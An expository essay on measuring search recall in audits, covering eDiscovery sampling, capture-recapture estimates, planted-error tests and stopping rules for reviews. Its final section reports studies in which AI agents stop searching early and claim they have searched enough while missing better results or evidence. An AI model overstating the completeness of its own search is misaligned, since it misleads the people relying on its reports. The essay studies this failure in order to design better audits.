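Lawyers can often tolerate missing some documents. *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery* (2022) estimates that even at 50% recall, the missed documents contain a new topic in less than 5% of cases. That may be good enough when many documents contain the same information, but it is little reassurance when only one line contradicts a claim.

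### From missed entries to recall

To calculate recall from a limit on missed entries, the auditor also needs to know how many relevant entries the search found. Suppose the search missed at most 500. Its recall is at least 80% if it found 2,000, but could be below 1% if it found three.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's limits hold only if the auditor fixes the search before looking at the sample. If the auditor finds the name `holdout_b` in a sampled entry and adds it to the search, they have to draw a new sample to test the improved search. The basic calculation also assumes that the reader recognizes every relevant entry in the sample. If a language model reads the sample and recognizes only 70% of the relevant entries, the auditor has to divide the limit by 0.7, which raises a limit of 500 to about 710.

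Disagreement over what is relevant can distort a recall estimate even more. In a 2026 case study for the law firm Redgrave, an expert read a random 1,000 of 45,004 documents and marked 73 as relevant. Measured against the expert's judgments, a generative AI tool had a recall of 87.7% and an older machine-learning process had 64.4%.

Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, found that the comparison between the AI tool and the older process was uneven. The older process counted a document as found only if junior lawyers also marked it relevant, and they rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted. Without the lawyers' decisions, the older process had a recall of 97.2%, although it selected about three quarters of the collection. When the lawyers' decisions were applied to both, the AI tool's recall fell to 59.5%. Most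 of the older process's apparent misses were therefore documents that it had found but a person had rejected. It makes sense for an auditor to count these separately from documents that the search never found, because the two problems need different fixes.

### Estimating the total from two searches

The overlap between two searches gives another estimate of what is missing. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

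Suppose a grep finds 30 places where the code reads data, an embedding search finds 24, and 18 places appear in both lists. Grep found 18 of the 24 places on the embedding list, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all such places, there are 30 / 0.75 = 40 in total. In general, if the searches find $n_1$ and $n_2$ items with $m$ in common, the total is about

$$N\approx\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

The two searches found 36 different places between them, so about four are still missing.

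This assumes that an item missed by one search is no harder for the other to find. Suppose another 20 places in the code build the file name from parts and have no descriptive comments, so neither search can find them. The estimate is still 40, but the true total is 60, so 24 places are missing instead of four. Running nearly the same search twice is even worse, because the lists match almost perfectly and the estimated number of missing items is close to zero. The estimate can also be too high if the two searches tend to find different items, because their overlap is then small. This can happen with BM25 and embeddings, which do well on different queries.

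Shared misses also reduce the benefit of a second auditor. *Context Engineering* (2026) calculates that if two independent tools each detect 55% of defects, together they detect 79.8%. But if the second detects only a fifth of what the first missed, together they detect 64%. Language models do share misses. In Dong's study of Python programs, three model families all missed the same 57 of 110 defective programs.

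Software engineers have used capture-recapture to decide whether to keep inspecting a document for defects. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) says that useful estimates need at least four inspectors. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that account for some bugs being harder to find than others.

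Small counts make the estimate unstable. If one search finds three items and another finds two, with one item in common, the estimated total is six, but with none in common the formula divides by zero. The method therefore suits questions with dozens of answers, such as where the code reads data, and works poorly when the auditor is looking for a single decisive line. When both searches tend to miss the same items, as they usually will, the auditor should treat the estimate as a minimum.

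### Planting errors to test an auditor

An experimenter can also measure recall by planting errors and counting how many the auditor finds, as Queen and colleagues did with altered claims. If an auditor finds 18 of 20 planted errors, the estimated recall is 90%, although with only 20 planted errors the true figure could be as low as 72% at 95% confidence. If the same auditor also finds nine real errors, there are probably about 9 / 0.9 = 10 in total, including one the auditor missed.

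Both estimates are too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. Suppose half the real errors are simple mismatches between the report and the results file, and the auditor finds 95% of them. The other half, like `holdout_b`, require the auditor to connect several files, and the auditor finds 20% of them. The true recall is 57.5%, but a test that plants only mismatches would estimate it at 95%.

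Errors that take little work to plant can be easier to find than real mistakes. If someone changes one number in a report, the correct number stays in the results file, and a simple comparison reveals the change. A real mistake made early in a project usually carries through to the results, log and report, so the files agree.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's method has a similar limit. They test a search on altered versions of relevant items, such as paraphrases or misspellings, and their guarantee covers only the kinds of alteration that the experimenter chose in advance. It is therefore better to plant several kinds of error, including some copied from real past failures, and to report recall for each kind. To plant a `holdout_b` error, the experimenter would have to rerun the tuning on test data so that the log, threshold and results all changed together.

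### Rules for when to stop reading

People who screen studies for medical reviews read them in ranked order and need a rule for when to stop. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes software that offers two such rules. The first is to stop after a set number of irrelevant records in a row. The second, by Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, uses a statistical test to estimate whether the reviewer has reached a target recall, such as 99%, with a chosen confidence.

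Repeatedly checking whether a search has reached its recall target can make it stop too early. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes a rule that stops the first time an estimate from a sample exceeds the target. Each check is another chance for the estimate to be too high by luck, so the true recall may well be below the target. Swab, writing in a medical library journal, reports that as of July 2025, tools that automatically eliminate records were not recommended for reviews by Cochrane, a leading publisher of medical evidence.

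*Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) compared stopping rules on 135 questions about the accuracy of medical tests. For each question, it checked whether the evidence read so far led to the same conclusion as all the evidence. The table covers conclusions about whether a test detects more than 75% of the people who have a disease.

| When the rule stops | Relevant studies found | Documents left unread | Same conclusion |
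|---|---|---|---|
| The estimated accuracy is clearly above or below 75% | 41.5% | 74.1% | 92.6% |
| New relevant studies become rare | 90.9% | 74.7% | 98.1% |
| Estimated recall reaches a target | 98.3% | 60.0% | 100% |
| The search has found three relevant studies chosen at random beforehand | 99.9% | 48.6% | 99.6% |

The first rule, their own, found less than half of the relevant studies but usually led to the right conclusion. Each study adds a little to an average, so missing some often doesn't change the conclusion. But the second rule found more than twice the share of relevant studies and reached the right conclusion somewhat more often, while leaving about as many documents unread.

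Patent searches are more like audits, because one earlier document can be enough to reject an application. In their work on decision theory, Fletcher and Stevenson tested rules for when to stop reading on 1,000 applications, half of which had such a document in the collection. One of their rules required reading an average of 3.4 documents and led to the right decision 89.1% of the time. A rule designed to reach a target recall required reading 2,148 and always led to the right decision.

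The rule that read fewer documents rejected an application only after finding a relevant document, so in this test it could never wrongly reject a valid one. Its only errors were passing about 22% of the 500 applications it should have rejected. Fletcher and Stevenson still rate it higher because their scoring penalizes every document read. At their settings, avoiding one of these errors is worth reading only 200 more documents. Avoiding a false "all clear" is worth much more reading than that to an auditor whose language model can read a log entry for a fraction of a cent.

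### Language models that decide they have seen enough

A language model can sometimes judge every record, which removes the need to stop early. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to screen titles and abstracts, then had an engineer judge a random sample of 322 records without seeing the model's decisions. Of the 53 records that the engineer included, the model had excluded two, or 3.8%. With so few relevant records, the true miss rate could be as high as 11% at 95% confidence.

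Agents that choose when to stop searching are less reliable. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping agents on sites designed to steer their choices. In all 50 of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs in the hard setting, the agent stopped on the first of 88 result pages and bought an acceptable product, missing a better one further down the results. Agents often said they had searched enough, in both failed and successful runs. *DoGBench* (2026) cites an earlier study in which trained search agents answered before gathering enough evidence in 76.5% of runs.

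Other research tries to make agents stop sooner. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) found that an agent made 27.3% of its searches when it could already answer correctly. On 10 of 200 questions, further searching turned a right answer into a wrong one. Each question needed only one right answer, so a stopping rule based on them could end an audit too early.

*Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) acknowledges that its agent may judge the evidence sufficient without having found everything. An auditor can set the stopping condition before the search begins instead of leaving it to the agent. For example, the auditor could require the agent to open every file that reads data, list every log line that doesn't fit a known harmless format, and then check a random sample of what it hasn't read.
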